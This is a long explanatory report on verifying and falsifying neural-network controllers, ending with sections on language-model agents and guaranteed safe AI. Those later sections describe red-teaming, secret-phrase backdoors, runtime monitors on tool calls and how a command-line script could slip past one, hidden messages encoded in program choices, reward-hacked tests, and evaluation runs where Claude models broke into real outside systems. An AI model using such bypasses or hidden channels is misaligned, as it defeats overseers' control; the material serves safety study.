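VerticalCAS is a closed-loop system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is descending, 25 seconds before the two meet horizontally. It must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for the next 10 seconds. The pilot may respond to each advisory with several accelerations, but the tools considered only a pilot who always chooses the middle one and a pilot who always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach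 agreed on all eight cases.

| Initial descent (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

The violations in the last row aren't evidence against the networks, because no advisory could have met the requirement. The strongest upward acceleration in the benchmark is a third of gravity, or 10.7 ft/s². An aircraft that starts 133 feet above the intruder and descends at 28.5 ft/s will be less than 98 feet above it after two seconds, even if the pilot pulls up that hard immediately. The violations also aren't near-collisions, since the 10 seconds end 15 seconds before the aircraft meet. For the same reason, the proofs don't establish that the aircraft pass each other safely.

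The other benchmarks show where the tools struggle. A dash in the table below means that Sasaki and colleagues list no result for that tool.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | – | not proved |
| Same robot, training for robustness | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 8 s |
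| Quadrotor with 12 state variables | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | – | not proved |
| Pole on a cart | proved for a smaller starting set | not proved | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | not proved | – | – | not proved |

For the robot, training affected verification time more than the choice of tool did. CORA verified the robust controller, which was trained on whole sets of states, about 180 times as fast as the one trained on single points.

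A result reported as "proved" may apply to a changed version of the problem. CORA proved the pole's requirement only after its team cut each side of the starting set to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the volume. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor's requirement for a starting set a hundred times narrower than the original in each of six directions. The tool immrax assumes that the network updates its output continuously instead of at intervals. Under that assumption, a pendulum controller that the other three tools had proved safe violates its requirement.

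No tool has solved the full docking problem, in which the spacecraft must stay below a speed limit for 40 seconds. The limit rises with distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the limit's nonlinear form and report that CORA's reachable set "explodes", although simulated runs look stable. The starting set also leaves little margin. At its worst corner, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so a small overestimate is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach solved an easier version after its team halved the range of starting velocities.

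### Replacing the camera with an image generator

This method doesn't directly apply to a camera-based controller, because the verifier would need to know which images the camera can take in each state. Some researchers train a second network to generate these images from the system's state and a few extra numbers, called latent variables, that represent everything else in the scene. Connecting this generator's output to the controller's input produces one larger network that maps states and latent variables to commands. The images become an intermediate layer, so the verifier has only a handful of inputs to bound.

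The competition includes a network of this kind for an aircraft that taxis by camera, as TaxiNet does. The network comes from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), by Katz, Corso, Strong and Kochenderfer. Its four inputs are the distance from the centreline, the heading error and two latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8. The task is to prove that, in each small region of states, the steering command stays within a fixed margin of a straight-line formula. An engineer can then use the formula and its margin in place of both networks to compute the reachable set.

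The proof assumes that, for any given state, the generator can produce every picture the real camera could take, using permitted values of the latent variables. The two latent variables must therefore account for the light, the weather, the markings and the dirt on the lens. A generator trained only on morning pictures probably wouldn't produce the afternoon shadow that misled TaxiNet, so the proof would omit that case without any warning.

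Engineers can test the assumption on real photographs that weren't used to train the generator. For each one, they search for the latent values that reproduce it most closely and measure the remaining difference. If the difference is always small, they can try to prove that the controller tolerates a change of that size around every generated picture, though the proof must then treat every pixel as an input again. The photographs are only a sample, so they provide only statistical evidence that the proof covers the images the camera will produce.

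A counterexample from a combined network is also ambiguous. In another of the competition's benchmarks, a generator draws a car at a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The leading verifiers proved 8 of the 21 problems and found counterexamples to 12. In those 12, the estimate falls outside the allowed margin, but someone has to look at the picture to tell whether the generator drew the car badly or the second network estimated the distance badly.

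## Using the methods in industry and in operation

Carmakers routinely simulate their control software. Engineers model the controller and the machine, run the two models together, and later repeat the tests with the real code and hardware. Using a falsifier to search those simulations is newer, and much of the public evidence for it comes from trials by companies' own researchers.

### Engine control at Toyota

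Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues explain in *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems* why a group at Toyota turned to falsification. Even extensive simulation can't cover every case, and proof tools can't handle carmakers' models, which contain lookup tables, variable delays, frequent switching between modes, old code, and parts whose equations nobody has. A falsifier only has to run the model, so it can work with all of these.

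The group also gave outside researchers realistic models to work on. *Powertrain Control Verification Benchmark*, by Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues, presents three models of a controller that keeps an engine's air-to-fuel ratio near the value at which the catalytic converter works best. The most detailed has lookup tables and delays, and the group judged that researchers could attempt nothing stronger than falsification on it. The second removes the delays and replaces the tables with continuous functions. The third uses only polynomials.

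Duggirala, Fan and colleagues (2015), in *Meeting a powertrain verification challenge*, reported what they believed was the first proof for a model from this set. Roohi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical verification of the Toyota powertrain control verification benchmark*, used statistical methods rather than a proof for the fullest model. They simulated the code generated from the model and concluded that the requirements hold for at least 98% of the possible initial operating conditions.

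*Combining Requirement Mining, Software Model Checking and Simulation-Based Verification* (Yamaguchi, Kaga and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier trial of a model checker on production code, a single module that calibrates a sensor. The work took 560 minutes over seven attempts. Half of that time, 280 minutes, went on working out what the module's counterexamples meant for the whole engine, and another 110 minutes went on writing and revising the property.

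The difficulty is that a model checker lets a module's inputs take any value, including values that the rest of the engine never produces. Toyota and the University of California, Berkeley, therefore tried a combination of methods on an engine controller with 300,000 lines of C code, connected to a simulated engine. They planted a fault that pushed an actuator's output past its limit of 150 only when several other modules were in a particular combination of states. The search had three steps:

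1. Breach, the falsification tool, mined a range for each of the module's inputs. It proposed ranges from simulated runs, searched for a run that left them, and widened them until it found no more.
2. A model checker looked for inputs within those ranges that made the module exceed 150.
3. Breach searched the whole simulated engine for a run that drove the module to that point.

For the third step, let xᵢ(t) be the module's inputs during a run and cᵢ their values in the counterexample. Breach tried to falsify

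always ((x₁(t) − c₁)² + (x₂(t) − c₂)² + … ≥ ε).

A run that violates this formula brings the module very close to the counterexample, so the robustness value measures how far a run is from the counterexample. The combination found a run in which the output exceeded 150, and took over 20 minutes less than falsification alone.

The mined ranges also ruled out an absurd counterexample, with an atmospheric pressure of 3.5 bar, that the model checker had returned without them. But the mined range for pressure was 0 to 1 bar, which includes a vacuum and excludes the pressures slightly above 1 bar that are common at sea level. A mined range reflects the simulations it came from, and the model checker would miss a fault that appears only outside that range.

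The trial shows that the tools can work on code of production size. However, it involved only one planted fault, so it doesn't show how often the method finds faults that nobody planted, and the controller had no learned parts. The trial is also not evidence that Toyota tests every controller with a falsifier before release.

### Self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars routinely test new software in simulated scenarios. Waymo, for example, has published simulations of real fatal crashes in Arizona in which its software replaces a driver. A fixed collection of scenarios is good at catching faults that return after an update, but testing counts as falsification only when an algorithm varies the scenarios to search for a failure.

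Some companies also run such searches. In *From Research to Practice*, developers at some of these companies reported using methods similar to splitting. Interviews aren't enough to determine how much the searches affect a company's decision whether to release a car. Most of the published work with formal specifications, such as the track tests with Apollo, comes from university groups with industrial partners.

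### Trials in aviation

Assured Autonomy, the DARPA research programme behind Boeing's TaxiNet prototype, also paid for part of the work on VerifAI, as Dreossi and colleagues acknowledge.

European work has gone more directly towards certification. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace reported on a trial with a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. They used formal methods to check that the network's output is stable, withstands disturbances and behaves as intended. Mechanics use the estimate on the ground, so there is time to catch an error before it affects a flight.

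EASA and Collins concluded that the tools needed to scale further. Verifiers have since improved, and in the 2026 competition the best one solved every problem on networks that do a similar job, but those networks have far fewer inputs than one that processes camera images.

### Standards for road vehicles

The three most important documents for cars with learned components do not require falsification or proof, but each requires evidence that these methods can supply.

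| Document | What it requires | What these methods can supply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Control of hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a misread scene | Hazardous scenes that nobody had listed, and bounds on how often failures remain | Standard, published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements, suitable data and a safety argument for AI components | Limits on a network's error, robustness proofs, and error tables that reveal gaps in the data | Specification, published in December 2024 |
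| UL 4600 | A safety case for a self-driving product, made up of claims, arguments and evidence | Any of these results, and monitors that check the claims in use | First published in 2020, third edition in 2023 |

ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The scene in which an orange vehicle hid the traffic cones from the network was hazardous, but the developer didn't know about it until VerifAI's search found it. A successful repair would make it harmless. A developer also has to argue that few unknown hazards remain. A list of counterexamples can't support that claim, but simulations sampled at random from the operating distribution can, within the limits of the simulator.

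UL 4600 lets developers choose their evidence, but they must defend it. A million simulation runs are weak support for a safety claim unless the developer also explains how the tool chose the runs, which features varied and how well the simulator matches real driving.

The European Union's AI Act adds little to this directly. It leaves motor vehicles and civil aviation largely to their own sectors' rules, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

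### Rules for aviation

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that certifying aircraft software traditionally means tracing each function to a documented requirement and showing through tests that the software meets it. This tracing fails for a trained network, because no line of its code corresponds to "detect the centreline".

EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) describes a longer, W-shaped development process in which engineers verify the network twice. They check the trained model, then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and check it again. The second check matters particularly for proofs, because rounding can make a property that was proved for the trained model fail for the converted one.

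In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) listed questions an authority might ask an applicant. One is whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. Another is how the operator detects falling performance or changes in the data after deployment. An applicant could answer the first question partly with a Scenic program, which records the conditions tested, and the second with a runtime monitor.

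The paper also discusses tools that use AI. A tool may not need official approval if someone independently checks everything it produces, but it does if engineers rely on its output without checking it. By that rule, a language model that proposes inputs for a falsifier is easy to accept when it finds a crash, because the simulator confirms the crash. A language model that translates requirements into formulas needs either approval or an engineer to check every formula.

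These rules are not yet final. EASA drafted its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the AI Act and published it in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its wider guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

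The industry's own process standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have worked together on AI since 2019. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a separate report on reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027.

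Even the finished rules may not specify which tools engineers should use. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives, but no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods for meeting them. A company that wants credit for a proof or a falsification campaign therefore has to persuade the authority case by case.

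### Checking assumptions during operation

Every test or proof relies on a model of the environment, and the real environment may stop matching that model. A runtime monitor is a program that checks for this mismatch while the system operates.

| Assumption behind the test or proof | How a monitor can check it |
|---|---|
| The aircraft taxis only between 6 am and 6 pm | Read the clock |
| No other runway crosses this stretch | Compare the satellite position with the airport map |
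| The network's estimate of distance is accurate to 2 metres | Compare it with radar, where the radar can see |
| The car can brake at 8 m/s² | Compare the braking requested with the braking measured |

The last check works only once the car is braking, which may be too late. Engineers therefore rely on earlier signs of a slippery road, such as wheel slip or rain. An assumption that nobody wrote down can't have its own monitor. Some monitors flag any picture that looks unlike the training data, which helps with some of these cases but produces false alarms.

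A monitor can also check the specification itself. It can report a violation of always₀₋₂₀ (speed ≤ 120) as soon as the car's speed passes 120, but it can't confirm that the run satisfies the formula until the 20 seconds are up. If the requirement is that the distance to an obstacle never falls to zero, the violation occurs only when the car crashes, so a useful monitor has to act on an earlier sign.

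### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is one way to act in time. It has an advanced controller that performs well but nobody can verify, a simple baseline controller that engineers trust, and a switch between them. SOTER, a framework from Berkeley, applies the same pattern to robots.

Let R be the set of states from which the baseline controller provably keeps the system safe. Suppose the switch checks the state every T seconds and the baseline controller needs another δ seconds to take effect. The rule is to leave the advanced controller in charge only if

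every state the system could reach within T + δ seconds, whatever the advanced controller does, lies in R.

The time has to include both T and δ. If the state deteriorates immediately after passing a check, the switch detects this up to T seconds later, and the advanced controller's last command stays in effect for another δ seconds.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the baseline controller can be one that brakes as hard as possible. With a gap d, a speed v and a deceleration b, the car can still stop if d ≥ v²/(2b). The worst thing the advanced controller can do is accelerate. If its maximum acceleration is a, and τ stands for T + δ, the switch must act when

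d < vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b).

The first two terms are the distance covered before the brakes act, and the third is the stopping distance from the new, higher speed. The table gives the gap at which the switch must act for a car travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), if a is 3 m/s² and δ is 0.2 seconds.

| Braking available | Check every 0.1 s | Check every 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 33 m | 61 m |
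| 3 m/s² | 79 m | 119 m |

The calculation doesn't include the neural network, so a proof about the combined system depends only on the limits of the engine and the brakes. The proof gets no harder as the network grows from a thousand neurons to a billion, which is the main reason to use Simplex for systems that no verifier can handle.

However, the guarantee depends on the model of the machine. A switch set for braking at 8 m/s² acts far too late on a slippery surface that allows only 3 m/s². Engineers can assume poor braking at all times, but then the switch acts far too early on dry roads. Alternatively, they can add a monitor that estimates the grip and adjusts b.

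The guarantee also depends on sensors. If the switch gets its distances from the camera's network and the network misses an obstacle, both the controller and the switch will fail to respond to it. The radar in the emergency-braking example is independent of the camera but reaches only 30 metres. That is enough at up to about 42 mph with frequent checks and good brakes, but only up to about 26 mph on the slippery surface. The US braking standard goes up to 62 mph, so a car that had to meet it would need a longer-range radar.

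The baseline controller also needs its own requirement. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a collision behind it.

### The cost of false alarms

Every unnecessary switch does some harm, from jolting the passengers to causing a crash. Because dangerous moments are rare, even a highly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms.

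In the 2024 study of TaxiNet, the network that flagged risky pictures was right about 95% of the time or more on familiar runways. Suppose a monitor is right 95% of the time on both dangerous and harmless pictures, and one picture in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 pictures, it would flag 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so 98% of its alarms would be false. At San Francisco, the network's accuracy was 82% to 85%, and a monitor with that accuracy would raise at least three times as many false alarms.

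Successive pictures from one camera are nearly identical, so a monitor that misjudges one will probably misjudge the next. This limits how many false alarms can be avoided by waiting for three alarms in a row. If errors were independent, harmless pictures would produce three in a row only about once in 8,000 tries. At ten pictures per second, waiting for two extra pictures also adds 0.2 seconds to τ, which increases the 33 metres in the table to 39.

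If the switch returns control to the advanced controller as soon as the rule allows, that controller may bring the system straight back to the boundary, and the two controllers then alternate. Engineers usually return control only after the state has stayed well inside R for some time.

### What practitioners find difficult

The first problem for the Toyota group is missing requirements. Jin and colleagues report that companies rarely write requirements in a form that a tool can read. Many exist only in ordinary language or as broad aims, such as reducing exhaust emissions, with no link to what a particular component must do. Requirement mining can help by producing draft requirements for an engineer to review.

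Setting up a search also takes skill. *Stochastic Local Search* notes that designers often find it hard to choose how to describe the inputs, for example how many control points to use for a pedal. Its tool, SITAR, refines that description during the search, which leaves the engineer one less decision to make, though someone still has to set the ranges. SITAR falsified requirements on an early prototype of an industrial-sized engine controller.

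The tools' effect on working time is less clear. Kapinski, Deshmukh and colleagues (2016), in *Simulation-Based Approaches for Verification of Embedded Control Systems*, write that testing and verification take up a significant share of development effort, so even modest savings would be valuable. But the 20 minutes saved in the engine trial is based on the total time taken by mining, model checking and falsification. The comparison doesn't show whether engineers spent fewer hours preparing the search and interpreting its results, which took most of the 560 minutes in the earlier attempt.

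The cost of a simulator ranges from almost nothing for some teams to the largest expense for others. Engine developers already build simulations routinely, and Jin and colleagues argue for falsification partly because it can reuse them. A team testing a camera has no ready-made simulation to reuse, because it needs lifelike images. It can first search for failures in planning and control, which can be tested with crude graphics, and then spend its budget for real photographs and track time on the perception errors that affect how the car drives.

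## Applying the methods to language models and agents

Engineers can ask whether a language model, like a car, is a system S that satisfies the specification φ when acting in the environment E. With a language model, it is harder to say which inputs are similar, what φ should require and what E contains.

Local robustness is defined using a distance between inputs, such as a change of 2 brightness levels per pixel, but text has no agreed distance. A language model reads text as numbered tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The numbers are only labels, so token 500 is no more like token 501 than like token 9,000. Counting changed words doesn't work either, because "Take this with alcohol" and "Never take this with alcohol" differ by one word but give opposite instructions, while two sentences with the same meaning may share no words.

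*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. No formula defines "harmful", and whether advice harms someone can depend on many facts that the conversation doesn't contain. An engineer could forbid advice that the model believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably extract a model's beliefs. A measurable substitute, such as a list of banned phrases, may track harm well until training rewards the model for satisfying that substitute.

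An agent also has a wider environment, because it is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment system. Its environment can include the internet and people who try to mislead it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into real systems belonging to three organisations, from machines that Anthropic wrongly believed had no internet connection. A proof that the models could harm only simulated companies would not have applied to these runs, because it would have assumed that the machines were offline.

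### Proofs about small models and narrow sets of prompts

If the permitted inputs form a short list, an engineer can run the model on all of them. When the model always gives the same output for the same input, passing every check proves that it meets the requirement on those inputs. Suppose a spam filter's answer must stay the same whichever synonyms a sender uses. A 10-word message with five choices for each word has 9.8 million versions, few enough to run through a small model, but a 30-word message has about 10^21, which is far too many.

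A verifier can check such a set without listing every message in it. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. For each word, the verifier draws a box around the embeddings of the five choices, then computes bounds on the output as it would for an image. A successful proof covers every combination of synonyms. The boxes also contain points that correspond to no word, so the verifier may fail to prove a property that holds for every real message.

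Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, are harder to bound than simple ReLU networks. They combine information from different words as a weighted average, and both the weights and the values depend on the input. If a transformer averages two values that both equal 1, the result is 1 whatever the weights are. But if the verifier records only that each weight lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and not that the weights add up to 1, its bounds on the result are 0.4 and 1.6. Over many layers, such errors can make the bounds useless.

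The vision transformers in the verification competition have fewer than 80,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. Even strong supporters of formal methods don't expect proofs about whole models of that size. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, says so in a comment on Nora Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

A proof about the spam filter concerns a single output, but a chatbot writes one token at a time. Each token becomes part of the next input, so a proof about a 200-token answer has to follow 200 passes through the network. Most chatbots also choose tokens at random, with probabilities the network computes. In exact arithmetic these probabilities are never zero, so any sentence is possible unless the software discards unlikely tokens. If it doesn't, the claim that the model never writes a given sentence is false,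 and the engineer can at best prove that the sentence has a small probability.

### Searching for prompts that fail

Falsification only requires running the model, so it works on models of any size. For language models, people usually call it automated red-teaming. A program, often another language model, proposes a prompt, the model under test answers, and a judge model scores how harmful the answer is. The search uses that score to choose the next prompt, much as VerifAI uses the robustness value.

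A robustness value is computed from a formula, so its sign correctly shows whether the simulated run satisfies that formula. A judge can be wrong, so an answer it marks as harmful is only a candidate counterexample until someone reads it. Searching for prompts that raise the judge's score will also turn up prompts on which the judge makes mistakes. Engineers can remove some of these false counterexamples by rescoring the results with a second judge that was not used in the search.

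The judge's misses also weaken what we can conclude from a test with no flagged answers. Suppose the judge flags none of the answers to 3,000 prompts drawn at random from real use. With 95% confidence, it would flag at most about 0.1% of all answers. If it catches only 70% of harmful answers, up to about 0.14% of all answers may be harmful. For a service that answers 100 million prompts a day, that could mean about 140,000 harmful answers a day.

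Real users may also behave differently from those in the sample, and some try to make the model fail. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. An attacker with access to the training process could plant a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase. Finding the phrase can be as hard as breaking a code, so a search would almost certainly miss it.

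With agents, a program can often replace the judge. If an agent must never delete a customer's file, the program can check the disk after each run. The search can vary the user's request, the emails the agent reads and the errors its tools return, just as a Scenic program varies cars and weather. Any failure it finds is a real counterexample within the test environment. Because the model chooses tokens at random, an engineer may have to repeat the scenario several times to see the failure again.

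### Rules on an agent's actions

An agent's tool calls are much easier to specify than its prose. A call such as "refund £40 on order 12" has a name and arguments, so a program can check whether a sequence of calls satisfies a formula. The order of calls usually matters more than their exact timing, so researchers write the formulas in linear temporal logic.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a runtime monitor that checks each proposed tool call before it runs. Agent-C adds the call to the sequence of earlier calls and tests whether the longer sequence follows the rules. For example, it rejects a call if the rules require the agent to authenticate a user first and the agent has not done so. The rules can also refer to the data that tools read or change.

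*MENTOR* (2026) describes a monitor that combines rules about the order of actions, limits on their arguments, and tasks that the agent must complete before it finishes. The table shows how such a monitor would handle an invented refund agent. The agent must check the customer's identity before any refund, never refund more than the price, and send a confirmation before finishing.

| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
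|---|---|---|
| Refund £40 | blocked | no identity check yet |
| Check identity | allowed | |
| Refund £400 | blocked | the order cost £40 |
| Refund £40 | allowed | |
| Finish | blocked | no confirmation sent |
| Send confirmation | allowed | |
| Finish | allowed | |

When MENTOR blocks a call, it tells the agent which call must come first or how to correct the arguments. With access to the model's token probabilities, it can also block the tokens of unsafe calls and make those of useful calls more likely.

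Blocking can prevent a forbidden action, but it can't make the agent perform a required one. The agent may keep proposing useless calls, and the monitor can only stop it from finishing. The monitor also has to look ahead. Deleting the customer's email address breaks none of the three rules, but afterwards the agent can't send the confirmation. MENTOR uses a graph of a task's stages that marks the unsafe and useful calls at each stage. A graph like this can rule out calls that would make a later violation unavoidable.

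The monitor guarantees that the calls that run satisfy the formula, whatever the model proposes. As with the Simplex architecture, the proof gets no harder as the model grows. However, the guarantee holds only if every action passes through the monitor in a form it can interpret. An agent with an unrestricted command line could issue the £400 refund through a script, which the monitor would record only as "run command".

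Some rules depend on what a text means, for example whether a manager's email approves a payment. MENTOR uses a language model to label such texts. If a label is wrong, the agent can pay without approval even though the monitor enforces the formula perfectly. A labeller that is right 99% of the time has only a 61% chance of getting 50 independent labels all correct, and an attacker who writes the email can greatly increase the error rate. A safer design has the manager press a button that records the approval, so no model has to interpret an email.

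### Programs that come with a proof

Another option is to check the model's output instead of the model. A language model writes a program and a proof that the program meets a specification. A proof assistant then checks every step of the proof using a small trusted program called a kernel. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people can inspect it.

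The specification still has to be right. Suppose it requires only that a sorting program's output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof is trivial. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Proofs prevent one kind of cheating. A model rewarded for passing tests may write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that a kernel is much harder to exploit this way because the proof must cover every case. He set up a programme on such methods at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

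When a language model writes a program that is then proved correct, the proof covers the program and not the model. Each new program needs its own proof, and a model that writes correct code may still give dangerous medical advice. But engineers don't have to trust the model, because the proof assistant's kernel rejects any invalid proof, regardless of its source.

A correct program could still carry a hidden message from the model, because the model chooses among the programs that meet the specification. If 1,024 programs meet it, the choice can encode 10 bits. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the model can only supply it or decline. This works better for problems with one numerical answer than for programs, where even renaming a variable gives another solution. When there are many solutions, she suggests limiting how much information the choice can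 carry.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose translating old C code into Rust, a programming language designed to prevent many memory errors. The C program supplies most of the specification, because the Rust version must behave the same way. But copying its behaviour exactly would also copy its security flaws, so the specification must exclude those. Researchers have solved only simple cases so far.

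The best precedent for verified software is DARPA's HACMS programme, which predates language models and put formally verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's revised plan of May 2026, reports that these components held up under sustained attack by testers, but that proving software correct has scaled poorly to larger programs. Meanwhile, writing software has become much faster. Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

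### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want similar guarantees for AI systems that act in the world. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. In the version Omohundro describes, the AI system can remain a black box, but it submits each solution with a proof, and a "gatekeeper" program lets the solution take effect only if the proof is valid.

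The paper ranks ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table gives a low and a high level for each.

| Component | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 4: a model proved to be a sound abstraction of physical laws |
| Safety specification (0 to 7) | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | 6: hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety properties |
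| Verifier (0 to 10) | 4: automated red-teaming | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, which rules out red-teaming alone.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build a good enough world model, because chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules and a proof would also need accurate data about starting conditions. Ammann replies that a model can be true without being precise. For example, it can put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the exact value. She argues that we can show a virus can't infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

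Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, calls the claim that such models can be both sound and useful "risible". Another critic asks how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues would give each modelled person a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities to them. Too broad a set makes every system fail, and too narrow a set may omit the behaviour that matters, as with the other drivers in a traffic model.

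Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the attacker might try. The attacker's knowledge may also be in a network that nobody can interpret.

Engineers can better defend a guarantee that accounts for the model's own unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Ammann suggests giving guarantees for short periods, with a backup controller ready to take over. But a hundred successive 10-step guarantees still give only 37% overall, unless a monitor detects when the model goes wrong.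 Engineers also have to justify their value of ε.

Some researchers hope to learn the world model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning a predictive model together with a symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that even when a world model predicts accurately, errors in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions.

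Critics also say that no formula can capture everything people mean by safety. Ammann proposes instead to specify which states are unacceptable in a particular application. Omohundro gives the example of a DNA synthesiser that makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The proof then has to show only that the machine makes no other sequences, and experts remain responsible for the list.

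Ammann concedes that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. Hatfield-Dodds objects that supporters talk about narrow, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about current or near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann replies that many narrow guarantees could still reduce the overall danger. For instance, verified software and secure power grids would leave a hostile person or AI system with fewer targets. This is a reasonable case for the work, but it falls short of a guarantee about a general-purpose agent.

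AI progress is most likely to weaken the objection that proofs take too much work. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that strong guarantees take a lot of work even for fairly simple properties of ordinary software, but they expect AI to do much of it. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but considers modelling and specification the harder part. In her plan for ARIA, Ammann likewise writes that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people must audit them carefully.

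Dickson also accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, replies that the specification can allow a small probability of harm, as long as the verifier establishes a limit on that probability.

### Where ARIA's programme stands

ARIA's £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. It was meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

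In November 2025, Dalrymple cancelled a planned competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. He said that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. It later dropped a second round of funding for applications to physical systems but let existing projects finish. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely.

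The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production software and hardware. They include work on containing AI agents and on protecting code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further call for proposals, due by 31 October 2026, which offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

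In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to develop verified software but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. In a later comment on Ammann's essay, he called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A supporter replied that ARIA's projects would provide tests, but the cancelled round would have funded more such tests on physical systems. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann has not yet decided whether to open another call for applications that year.
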